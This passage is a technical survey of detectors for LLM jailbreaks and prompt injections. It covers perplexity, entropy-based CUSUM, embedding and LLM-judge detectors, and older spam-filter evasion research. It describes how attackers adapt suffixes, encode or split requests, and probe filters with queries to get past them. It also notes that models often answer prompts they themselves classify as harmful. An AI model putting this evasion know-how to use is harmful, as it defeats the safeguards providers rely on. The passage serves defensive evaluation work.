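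The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. At 8.9%, a service with 100 attacks in a million prompts would get about 89,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 attacks. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" when used alone and suggested using it to choose which prompts get further checks.

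In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) adapted a newer, stronger attack, based on random search, to evade a windowed perplexity filter. The attack succeeded on 90% of 50 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 without the filter and on 62% with it. All of these adapted prompts also passed a whole-prompt filter.

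The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because their thresholds were very different. Jain and colleagues' filters flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed only 0.1%. To flag so few ordinary prompts, a filter has to let more unusual text through.

They also disagree about what counts as a successful defence. Getting past the windowed filter took about seven times as much computation as attacking with no filter. Jain and colleagues would count that in the filter's favour, since they proposed judging a defence by how much more computation it forces an attacker to use. Boreiko and colleagues think it creates a false sense of security. The attack also succeeded on 62% of requests against a much simpler filter of their own, which counts pairs of tokens, with less than a quarter of the computation. They conclude that the extra computation comes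 from running a large model to compute perplexity, not from real robustness. Both views seem partly right. The extra computation may deter someone who wants one answer, but it matters less if an attacker can reuse or share a prompt.

### Counting pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues' main filter did not use a neural network at all. It estimated each token's probability from the single token before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text:

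P(token | previous token) = number of times the pair occurs ÷ number of times the previous token occurs

This measure is called N-gram perplexity, here with N = 2. The filter added one to each pair's count so that an unseen pair would not have a probability of zero. It looked at windows of eight tokens and let through 99.9% of real text. It needs very little compute, because it only looks up numbers in a table, and an operator can see exactly which rare pair of tokens caused an alarm.

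The filter cut the success rate of the two strongest unadapted attacks to almost zero. Once adapted to the filter, the random-search attack succeeded on an average of 82% of requests across ten models, compared with 89% without a filter. Tightening the threshold to reject 5% of real text kept the attack's success rate below about 25% on Llama 2, but few providers would accept so many false alarms.

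The attacks designed from the start to produce fluent text did much worse than random search, with average success rates between 10% and 22% even without a filter. A perplexity filter could therefore be useful if it forced attackers to switch to these weaker methods, but in this test they could adapt the strongest one instead.

This filter's rejection rate also depends on the language of the request. It rejected only one of 300 harmful requests in English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the requests, it rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 37.7% in French and 29% in German, but none in Chinese or Korean. The requests were the same, so the differences weren't due to how harmful they were. The filter's counts came from a dataset that is officially English-only, and a provider with Finnish-speaking users would need different counts.

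NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* describes two perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding safety checks to chatbots. Both use a larger version of GPT-2. One measures perplexity at the beginning and end of a prompt, where an attacker might attach an optimized string. The other divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold, 89.79 by default. This treats long, fluent text as suspicious, the opposite of a plain perplexity filter. That makes some sense for hand-written jailbreaks, which can be long and wordy. But a prompt with a perplexity of 20 would exceed the threshold at about 1,800 characters, and many people paste in emails or reports longer than that.

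### Fluent instructions hidden in emails

For indirect prompt injection, a perplexity detector can score the retrieved text alone and ignore the user's prompt, so it might seem a better fit there. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Their attacks planted instructions in emails and calendar events to make Gemini, Google's assistant model, send private information to the attacker.

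One of their attack programs produced strings of random-looking tokens, much as GCG does. The filter detected 68% to 90% of these strings in emails, depending on the Gemini model and how the attack was made, and flagged at most 1% of harmless emails. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, detecting 81% with no false positives in the sample and 90.5% with 0.5% false positives.

Two other programs wrote their instructions in natural language. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, which Shi and colleagues already considered high, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They had built it against an undefended model, without trying to get past the filter. It simply had no unusual wording to detect. (They tested the Gemini 2.0 model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.)

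The high success rate contrasts with the weak results of the fluent attacks that Boreiko and colleagues tested, probably because the tasks differ. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests, while an injection may ask for something harmless, such as updating a calendar entry. Making the text fluent may therefore lower the success rate less for injections than for jailbreaks.

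### Adding up small rises with CPD Online

A fluent suffix may be slightly unusual throughout even if no single window stands out. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a step towards using this pattern in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. Their detector scores each token separately but also takes its neighbours into account, so it marks unbroken stretches of suspicious text.

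Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, went further with a detector called CPD Online. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before that token appears:

H = −(sum over all possible next tokens of p × log p)

Entropy is low when one continuation is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. Unlike perplexity, it doesn't depend on which token actually came next. A program that writes fluent attacks needs places where entropy is high, because there it can steer the model by choosing among many plausible tokens.

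The detector first computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions at the start of every conversation. The median gives it a normal level, and the typical distance from the median gives it a unit of measurement. It then converts the entropy at each token of the user's prompt into Z, the number of units above or below normal, and keeps a running total W:

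W = max(0, previous W + Z − k)

The constant k makes the detector less sensitive, and it is zero in the main tests. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. This is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

In the following invented example, the threshold is 8.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, single spike | 0.5 | −1 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
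| W, single spike | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Z, sustained rise | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| W, sustained rise | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | **8.5** |

The single spike in the first text is higher than anything in the second, but W soon falls back to zero. The sustained rise in the second text sets off the alarm at the sixth token. Because W was last at zero at the second token, the detector estimates that the attack began at the third.

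Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on six open models, with 1,012 attacks from five programs and 1,012 harmless prompts for each model. They chose harmless prompts whose perplexity matched that of the fluent attacks, so that whole-prompt perplexity would be useless as a detector. Its AUROC (the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt) was between 0.46 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

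The table compares CPD Online with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. F1 is like F2 but weights missed attacks and false alarms equally. The baseline is an F1 of 0.67, which a detector would get by flagging every prompt in this test.

| Model | Windowed perplexity: F1 | Windowed perplexity: AUROC | CPD Online: F1 | CPD Online: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
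| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online did better on most models, by margins ranging from zero to large. It was also better at locating the attack within the prompt. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where the alarm came inside the suffix, and the rest were false alarms. For windowed filters, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts were attacks with all the alarms inside the suffix. A provider could use the location to cut out the suffix instead of refusing the whole prompt.

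Most of the improvement came from the running total rather than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same running total to how improbable each token was, the quantity behind perplexity, F1 on Llama 2 7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. They kept entropy because the system prompt gave them a natural baseline for it. The signal that Alon and Kamfonas used in 2023 could therefore still help detect fluent suffixes once a detector accumulated it over many tokens.

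The error rates are still far too high for CPD Online to block prompts by itself. In a smaller experiment, also with harmless prompts matched to the attacks, it caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts. Ordinary traffic would probably be easier, since Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose these prompts to be difficult. But even if the false alarm rate were a hundred times lower, in a million prompts containing 100 attacks, CPD Online would catch 84 attacks and raise about 2,900 false alarms.

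The advantage over windowed filters also disappeared when the test used an attack program that had not been used to set the threshold. At the main setting, the windowed filters were ahead by 0.01 to 0.02 in F1. Real attackers can write new programs, so this test is probably closer to what a provider would face.

A more realistic use of a perplexity detector is as a first stage that decides which prompts need a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, and sent only the suspicious ones to Llama Guard, which takes about half a second per prompt. At the threshold with the best F1, this avoided 22% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 17% of those to the second. A stricter threshold avoided 42% and 34% with almost the same F1, but recall was two or three percentage points lower than when checking every prompt. The first stage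 adds very little computation because the chatbot already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes the prompt.

All of these attacks were suffixes optimized by a program. CPD Online looks for a change partway through a prompt, so it may miss a jailbreak that someone writes in one consistent style. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also warn that attackers could try to design suffixes that raise entropy less, but they did not test such suffixes.

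### Jailbreaks that people write

The 23 hand-written jailbreaks that LightGBM missed in 2023 were a small sample. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues reported a larger test with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts used role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, all in fluent language. Testing each prompt with six open models and five detector thresholds produced 3,000 records. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, and in 346 the model gave the forbidden answer.

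People had written these prompts to persuade a model, and normal prose was enough for that. They had not optimized the prompts to get past a perplexity filter. Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold could catch such prompts without also discarding most harmless traffic, because the prompts' perplexity is no higher than that of ordinary text.

The 3,000 records are weaker evidence for this than their number suggests, because they cover only 100 distinct prompts, repeated across models and thresholds. Zero detections in 100 prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%. The 346 successes also include repeats of the same prompt at different thresholds, and average about 69 per threshold out of 600 combinations of prompt and model.

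Pratap and colleagues also used a token-ratio detector with a 10-token window rather than LightGBM with perplexity and length, which did best in 2023. They did not run it on a large sample of harmless prompts, so the test did not measure its false-positive rate. Their prompts included no GCG suffixes, the attacks the detector was meant to catch, so the test cannot rule out that it flagged nothing because its thresholds were badly chosen.

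Still, the result is unsurprising. LightGBM also missed every hand-written jailbreak, and the detector in the Gemini test had the same weakness against fluent injections. Three detectors failed on three different sets of fluent text, so a poorly chosen threshold is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Unusual wording and forbidden topics

A spam filter that counts words captures some information about a message's topic, and spammers have trouble hiding that information because it is harder to sell mortgages without using the word "mortgage". Perplexity depends only on how ordinary the wording is, so a plain request for help with a weapon can have the same perplexity as a plain request for a recipe.

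Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filters' thresholds so that every harmful request in AdvBench passed. The filters still blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, which shows how little perplexity has to do with harm. They were meant to catch adversarial suffixes, leaving the model to refuse harmful requests in plain words. This approach fails when the jailbreak itself is in plain words.

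Attackers can also produce fluent wording easily, since language models can now write the plausible text that Lowd and Meek foresaw. A provider can still use perplexity to catch gibberish with little computation, but to catch a well-written jailbreak it needs a detector that responds to what the prompt is about.

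## Embedding detectors and the limits of similarity

An embedding detector tries to respond to what a prompt means by judging how closely the prompt's embedding resembles those of earlier attacks.

### From text to vector to score

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind. A small language model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, taking the surrounding text into account, and averages the token vectors into one vector of 384 numbers. The direction of this vector reflects the text's meaning, because the model was trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

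Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In an invented example with only three numbers per vector, a known attack has the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

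| New prompt | Vector | Length | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack in other words | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 8 + 0 + 6 = 14 | 14 ÷ 15 = 0.93 |
| A question about how such attacks work | (0, 4, 3) | 5 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 ÷ 15 = 0.67 |
| A request for a recipe | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.8 flags only the reworded attack. A threshold of 0.6 also flags the harmless question.

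The simplest detector compares each new prompt with a database of known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that stores embeddings of attacks collected from public sources and security tests, embeds each incoming prompt with the same model, and flags the prompt if its similarity to a stored attack exceeds the threshold. The alternative is to train a classifier on the embeddings of both attacks and harmless prompts. The classifier might be logistic regression, with weights for the numbers in the embedding instead of for words, or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

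In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) of NVIDIA tested both approaches. Their database held both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and each new prompt got the label of its closest match. This method caught 88% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of harmless prompts, while their best random forest caught 78% and flagged 0.9%. The two used different embedding models, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

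Speed is a large part of the appeal of embedding detectors. The fastest version of Ahmed and colleagues' detector takes about 38 milliseconds per prompt, compared with the 255 milliseconds they report for Llama Guard 2.

### Reconstructing an early result

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) gathered 467,057 prompts, of which 109,934 (23.5%) were malicious. They trained three kinds of classifier on embeddings from three models and kept a fifth of the prompts for testing. A random forest trained on OpenAI's embeddings did best, with an AUROC of 0.764, a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.870.

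These three numbers can't all measure how well the detector catches attacks. With 23.5% malicious prompts, that precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 4.1%. Loosening the threshold can't lower recall, so recall would stay at 87% or more over the remaining 95.9% of the false-positive range. The AUC would then be at least 0.87 × 0.959, or about 0.83.

The likely explanation is two common ways of computing the scores. Software can report precision and recall as averages over both classes, weighted by their size, so that "recall" includes the harmless prompts that the detector correctly let through. It can also compute AUC from the detector's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores, which makes AUC the plain average of the two classes' success rates. If r is the share of attacks caught and s the share of harmless prompts passed, then

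(r + s) ÷ 2 = 0.764

0.235r + 0.765s = 0.870

which gives r ≈ 0.56 and s ≈ 0.96. These values imply a weighted precision of 0.866, almost exactly the reported figure, so the reconstruction is probably right. The detector then caught about 56% of attacks, not 87%, and flagged nearly 4% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts with 100 attacks, it would catch 56 and raise about 36,000 false alarms.

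Ayub and Majumdar also report that their detector beat four public ones, but that comparison has a similar problem. One of the four has an AUC of 0.500, no better than chance, and a precision of 76.2%. A detector that guesses should have a precision of about 23.5%, the share of prompts that are attacks. The reported precision is close to the share of harmless prompts, about 76.5%, which suggests that someone swapped the classes for these detectors.

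### Substituting words and grouping them

Embeddings should at least cope with rewording, a serious weakness of word-based spam filters. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) showed that keeping only the most informative words, a standard way to improve these filters, made the weakness worse. Developers usually do this because a filter with too many features can learn chance patterns in its training mail. But if the filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", a spammer can write "cash" without raising the message's spam score.

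Earlier models of the spammer, including Lowd and Meek's, added a penalty for every word changed. Replacing "money" with "cash" counted as two changes, one word removed and one added. Li and Vorobeychik grouped interchangeable words and gave no penalty for swaps within a group, since the message still works. They then simulated attacks on four kinds of classifier, using up to 1,000 features from a collection of Enron emails. The classifiers reached their lowest error with more features under attack than without an attack.

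Their simplest remedy was to give the filter one feature per group, recording whether any word in that group occurs. If "money" and "cash" are in the same group, swapping one for the other doesn't change the feature. This method often beat earlier methods designed to resist adversaries on the Enron mail, but it did relatively poorly on another collection, Ling-Spam. Grouping words also discards differences between them that may help the filter recognise legitimate mail.

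An embedding model does some of this grouping without a list of synonyms. It also tolerates some kinds of noise. Ahmed and colleagues' detector caught all 60 prompts with GCG-style suffixes, apparently because the plainly worded harmful request still largely determined the vector. The grouping failed for text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The detector caught only 7 of 100 encoded harmful requests, but it caught all of them once Ahmed and colleagues added a step to decode them first.

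More fundamentally, Li and Vorobeychik grouped words that serve the attacker equally well, while embeddings group texts that are similar in meaning, and these groupings often differ. A role-play prompt and an encoded request can get the same forbidden answer without resembling each other, and a question about how a poison works can be very close in meaning to a request for help using it.

Reducing a prompt to a few hundred numbers can also discard useful detail. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, compared detectors on a collection of known jailbreaks. Classifiers using fixed features from the language model BERT reached an AUC of at most 0.912, while the best word-count classifiers reached 0.987. Retraining BERT for the task raised the AUC to 0.997. BERT was not originally trained to place similar sentences close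 together, so embeddings trained to do so might have done better.

### New attacks far from the known ones

A similarity-based detector has little basis for flagging an attack that resembles nothing in its training data. Galinkin and Sablotny's random forest missed only 4% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, a collection from Reddit, Discord and similar places, but most of the jailbreaks it was trained on came from the same research project's collection. On ToxicChat, a general set of chatbot prompts with about 2% labelled as jailbreaks, the forest missed 81%. A second forest, using another embedding model, missed 30% but flagged 4.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.2% for the first. Galinkin and Sablotny found slightly fewer real jailbreaks than ToxicChat lists, so some of the labels were wrong, but these errors can't explain a gap this large.

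Akinrele and Gowda (2026) measured the drop more systematically in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They trained logistic regression on embeddings of 694 prompts, then tested it on prompts from the same sources and on three sets from elsewhere. They also trained a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. The table gives averages over three random selections of training prompts.

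| Test prompts | Embeddings: AUC | Embeddings: recall at 1% false positives | Word counts: AUC | Word counts: recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.933 | 51% | 0.896 | 28% |
| New harmful requests, ordinary instructions | 0.828 | 19% | 0.673 | 11% |
| New injections, ordinary prompts | 0.803 | 6% | 0.743 | 4% |
| New injections, harmless look-alikes | 0.647 | 1% | 0.923 | 23% |

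On the two new sets with ordinary harmless prompts, embeddings ranked attacks better than word counts did, which is some evidence that they generalise beyond exact wording. Despite an AUC of 0.803, the detector caught only 6% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a real service would need a much lower false-positive rate. A larger training set might help. DeBERTa, a language model that Akinrele and Gowda retrained on the same few prompts, caught more attacks at the 1% rate on every set, but only 34% and 10% on these two.

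One reason for the drop is that a classifier can learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 collections of prompts. Many contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, and recognising the formatting of one of these collections was enough to classify its prompts correctly. Text embeddings were more similar within a collection (0.635 on average) than across collections (0.545). Fomin mainly tested classifiers that read a model's activations. One had an AUC of 0.996 when it was trained on other prompts from every collection, but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole collections.

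Ahmed and colleagues' detector may have benefited from the same shortcut. They took their harmful test prompts from new sources, but all their harmless prompts, for both training and testing, came from one collection. The reported recall of 95.9% could partly reflect how distinctive that collection is.

Hawkins and colleagues got a more encouraging result. For each of five types of jailbreak, they retrained BERT without that type and then tested it on that type. It missed between 0% and 8% of the jailbreaks it hadn't been trained on. The types with no misses had close relatives in the training data, and the highest miss rate was for appeals to ethics, the most distinct type. But nearly all of the jailbreaks came from a single collection, so the excluded types probably shared some of their style with the training data. The test shows that a detector can recognise a new variation on familiar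 material, which is easier than recognising an attack from a new source. Attacks also change over time, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective.

### Harmless prompts close to known attacks

The last row of Akinrele and Gowda's table covers the opposite mistake. Its harmless prompts innocently use words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" or "system". The classifier could barely tell these prompts from real injections using embeddings, but it did far better using word counts, probably because the real injections in this set used a few characteristic phrases. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the result to regularities in the test data, so it is not a good reason to return to counting words.

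Adding hand-written features for suspicious phrases, such as instructions to disregard rules, lowered the word-count classifier's AUC on the look-alikes from 0.923 to 0.778. Graham had the same trouble with his spam rules.

Embedding detectors are especially likely to flag honest requests from people who write fiction or study security. Jailbreaks often use role-play and invented scenarios, so a novelist's request can be close to a jailbreak in embedding space. A security researcher may even paste in a known attack and ask why it works. Changing the threshold can't separate two prompts that are equally similar to the known attacks. Unlike Graham's personal spam filter, a detector shared by all customers can't learn what is normal for one of them.

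Training a detector on attacks it missed can make it misclassify harmless prompts that look similar. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports on a classifier that caught 23.3% of attacks that used encoded or split-up text. Adding 24 such attacks to the training data raised this to 96.0%, but the classifier then handled only 9.3% of harmless prompts in similar forms correctly, down from 92.0%. The training data contained no harmless prompts of that kind, so the classifier learned to treat the form itself as evidence of an attack.

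Two public detectors in Fomin's tests, both retrained versions of DeBERTa, made very different trade-offs between catching attacks and flagging harmless prompts. The one from the company deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The one from Protect AI flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests.

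### Harmful meaning spread over a long text

Averaging the vectors of all tokens means that a short attack has little effect on the vector of a long document. Suppose 25 tokens of an attack are in a text of 500 tokens. To simplify, suppose also that the attack's average vector and the rest of the text's average vector have the same length and are at right angles. The attack alone has a similarity of 1 to its copy in the database. For the whole text, the similarity is

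0.05 ÷ √(0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.05

so the detector would see almost no resemblance. Real token vectors depend on their context, and not every embedding model averages them, but a single vector for a long text always has to summarise a lot of material. Whole-prompt perplexity has the same weakness.

Embedding models have length limits too. The four that Galinkin and Sablotny used accept between 512 and 8,192 tokens. Text beyond the limit needs its own embedding, or the detector will miss it.

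As with perplexity, scoring the text in windows helps with short attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector called DeFuse on injections that take effect when some condition is met. Given only the text of the attack, DeFuse had an AUC of 0.9999. When the attacks were hidden in other documents and DeFuse searched for them with a sliding window, its AUC was 0.977, and it caught 88.0% of attacks at a 4.7% false-positive rate. The attacks in the training and test data shared no building blocks, so DeFuse could not simply remember them. The paper calls the test on bare attack text unrealistic, and the drop in performance suggests that detectors tested only on isolated prompts may do worse when attacks are hidden in documents.

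Windows don't help if every part is harmless on its own. DrAttack, a published attack, splits a harmful request into pieces and places them in an innocent-looking structure for the model to reassemble. Ahmed and colleagues' detector caught none of 60 such prompts at its normal threshold of 0.25, but caught all of them at 0.03.

Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold caused no false positives, because none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027. But the same classifier's precision of 95.2% at the higher threshold implies that it flagged about 124 harmless prompts in a test set of that size. These results can't both be true of the same prompts, so it is unclear how many harmless prompts the lower threshold would flag. They suggest using it only when a prompt contains signs of this method, such as a claim to be doing research, but many honest users' prompts would contain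 those signs too.

### Asking a general model to judge

To recognise that scattered pieces form a harmful request, a detector has to work out what the writer is asking for. General language models can do this to some extent. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, July 2025) compared them with specialized detectors on a benchmark called BELLS. The general models' instruction was simply to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

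BELLS contains 330 harmless prompts, 330 direct harmful questions in 11 categories, and more than 4,000 jailbreak versions of harmful questions. The jailbreaks include encoded text, fictional scenarios and prompts that another language model had refined. The table shows some of the systems.

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful questions caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
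| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with a detailed instruction) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

(The paper's own summary table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. The order here agrees with its breakdown of direct questions by category.)

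LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request when they were worded plainly. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such products detect the surface patterns of known jailbreaks rather than harm. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also failed on simple encodings, although they recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks. LLM Guard's injection scanner is a retrained DeBERTa, not a database of embeddings, but it is also trained on examples of past attacks.

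The comparison is a little unfair to products built only to find jailbreaks, because a harmful question asked directly isn't a jailbreak, and their makers may expect the chatbot to refuse it. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to deal with both, which is reasonable if a customer relies on it alone. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it first labeled the prompts, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones. The tests date from January and February 2025. General models have become much more capable since, so they would probably do better now, but the specialized products may have improved too.

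Older and smaller models make poor judges. Galinkin and Sablotny found that GPT-3.5 flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub and missed 15% of the jailbreaks. The wording of the instruction also matters. Fomin tested four versions of the instruction on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, including nine in ten of the ordinary emails in one collection.

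Even GPT-4's false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 15,000 false alarms in a million prompts. Because the judge is a language model, an attacker can write text meant to mislead it.

A judge can still add protection when it is the same model as the chatbot. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered questions that they classified as harmful when asked separately to judge them. This happened in about 30% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over half for Mistral Large.

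Running a large model on every prompt is slow and expensive, so some systems first use similarity to catch familiar attacks. *GuardrailAgent* compares each prompt with the three most similar known jailbreaks and flags close matches. It then checks the remaining prompts against written descriptions of jailbreak strategies, which can catch an old trick in unfamiliar words. The first step makes it harder to reuse a published jailbreak unchanged, but a prompt isn't necessarily safe just because nothing like it is in the database.

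## What attackers learn by testing a filter

An attacker who can test a filter can change a message, send it again and keep the changes that help it get through. They don't have to predict how the filter will score it.

### How spammers found out what arrived

Email senders normally can't tell whether a message reached the inbox or the spam folder. Spammers could get around this with a web bug, a remote image embedded in the message. When the mail program requested the image, the spammer learned that someone had opened the message. Microsoft's *Understanding Web Beacon and HTML Form Filtering in Outlook Web App* explains that the request also confirmed that the address was valid, so opening one spam message could lead to more spam.

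In 2004, Graham-Cumming attacked the spam filter POPFile by sending one user 10,000 copies of a small spam message with random words added. He used a web bug to record which copies got through, then trained a second Bayesian filter on the results to find a small set of words that would get the message delivered. He considered the attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to learn what worked on one person's filter.

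Mail companies were already closing this channel. Internet News' *Hotmail Targets Web Beacons* (2003) reports that in May 2003 Hotmail began letting users block images from unknown senders. Outlook 2003 blocked remote images by default, according to the University of Vermont's *Blocking And Unblocking Images*. If the image never loads, the spammer can't tell whether the filter caught the message or the recipient read it. Non-delivery reports and error codes from the receiving mail server can also give a spammer feedback. Graham-Cumming thought that cutting off all these channels would trivially defeat an active attack.

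A spammer can test a large provider's filter by opening an account there, sending it mail, and looking in the inbox. Blocking images in other people's mail doesn't prevent this. A test account is much less useful against personal filters, since each one has learned from different mail.

### Reverse-engineering a linear filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how much an attacker could learn from such an account. They studied linear filters, such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which score a message by summing weights. The attacker doesn't know the weights but can query the filter by submitting any message and seeing whether the filter blocks it.

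The attacker has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and wants to get it past the filter with as little change as possible. In the simplest measure of change, each word added or removed counts as 1. Finding the least-changed version that gets through doesn't require learning all the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if an attacker can always find that version with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the attacker can only guarantee a version with at most k times the minimum change, the filter is "ACRE k-learnable".

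The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then turns one into the other a word at a time. In the invented mortgage example, the filter flags totals above 3. A legitimate message with the words "draft", "meeting", "Thursday" and "attached" has a total of −12. Removing all four words brings the total to 0, and the message still gets through. Adding "mortgage" raises it to 6, and the filter blocks it. The attacker now knows that "mortgage" has a positive weight, and has a blocked message to which they can add other words:

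| Test message | Total (hidden from the attacker) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 6 | Blocked |
| mortgage, draft | 2 | Gets through |
| mortgage, meeting | 3 | Gets through |
| mortgage, Thursday | 3 | Gets through |
| mortgage, attached | 4 | Blocked |

With four more queries, the attacker has identified three good words. The attacker misses "attached" because the message is 3 points over the threshold and the word's weight is only −2. Starting from a blocked message closer to the threshold would reveal weaker words too.

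If features can take any value, the attacker can measure their weights almost exactly. The attacker changes one feature until the filter's answer flips, then repeatedly halves the range that contains the flip point. Ten halvings narrow the range about a thousandfold. The attack that takes the least effort then changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of effort.

Words are either present or absent, so this method doesn't work for them. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient solution is known. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a message that gets through and makes it more like the one they want to send, by undoing a change or replacing two changes with one. They keep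 each step only if the message still gets through.

When no such step works, the search stops, and the message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If fewer than half as many changes were enough to get the message through, at least one of them would lower the score more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The search could then have replaced those two changes with that one, so it would not have stopped.

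Lowd and Meek simulated this attack on filters trained with the Hotmail data. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 10 words after 119,000 queries against the maximum entropy filter, and 23 words after 261,000 queries against naive Bayes. Using only 1,000 common words reduced the queries to about 10,000 and 25,000, and raised the number of changed words only to 12 and 34. The worst attacks changed 50% more words than the minimum needed, well below the theoretical limit of 100%.

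In 28% of the maximum-entropy runs and 16% of the naive Bayes runs, the attacker couldn't begin because other features determined the filter's answer, and swapping words in the body didn't change it. Lowd and Meek thought an attacker could usually get around this by changing the subject line or trying another pair of messages.

### What test messages are worth

A spammer usually wants a list of words that will work for many messages, so Lowd and Meek's good-word study tested two methods of finding one. The first method stopped once it had found enough good words, while the second kept testing to find the best ones by checking which good words could offset which spammy words. The table shows how many added words would get the median blocked spam message through the filter.

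| Method | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

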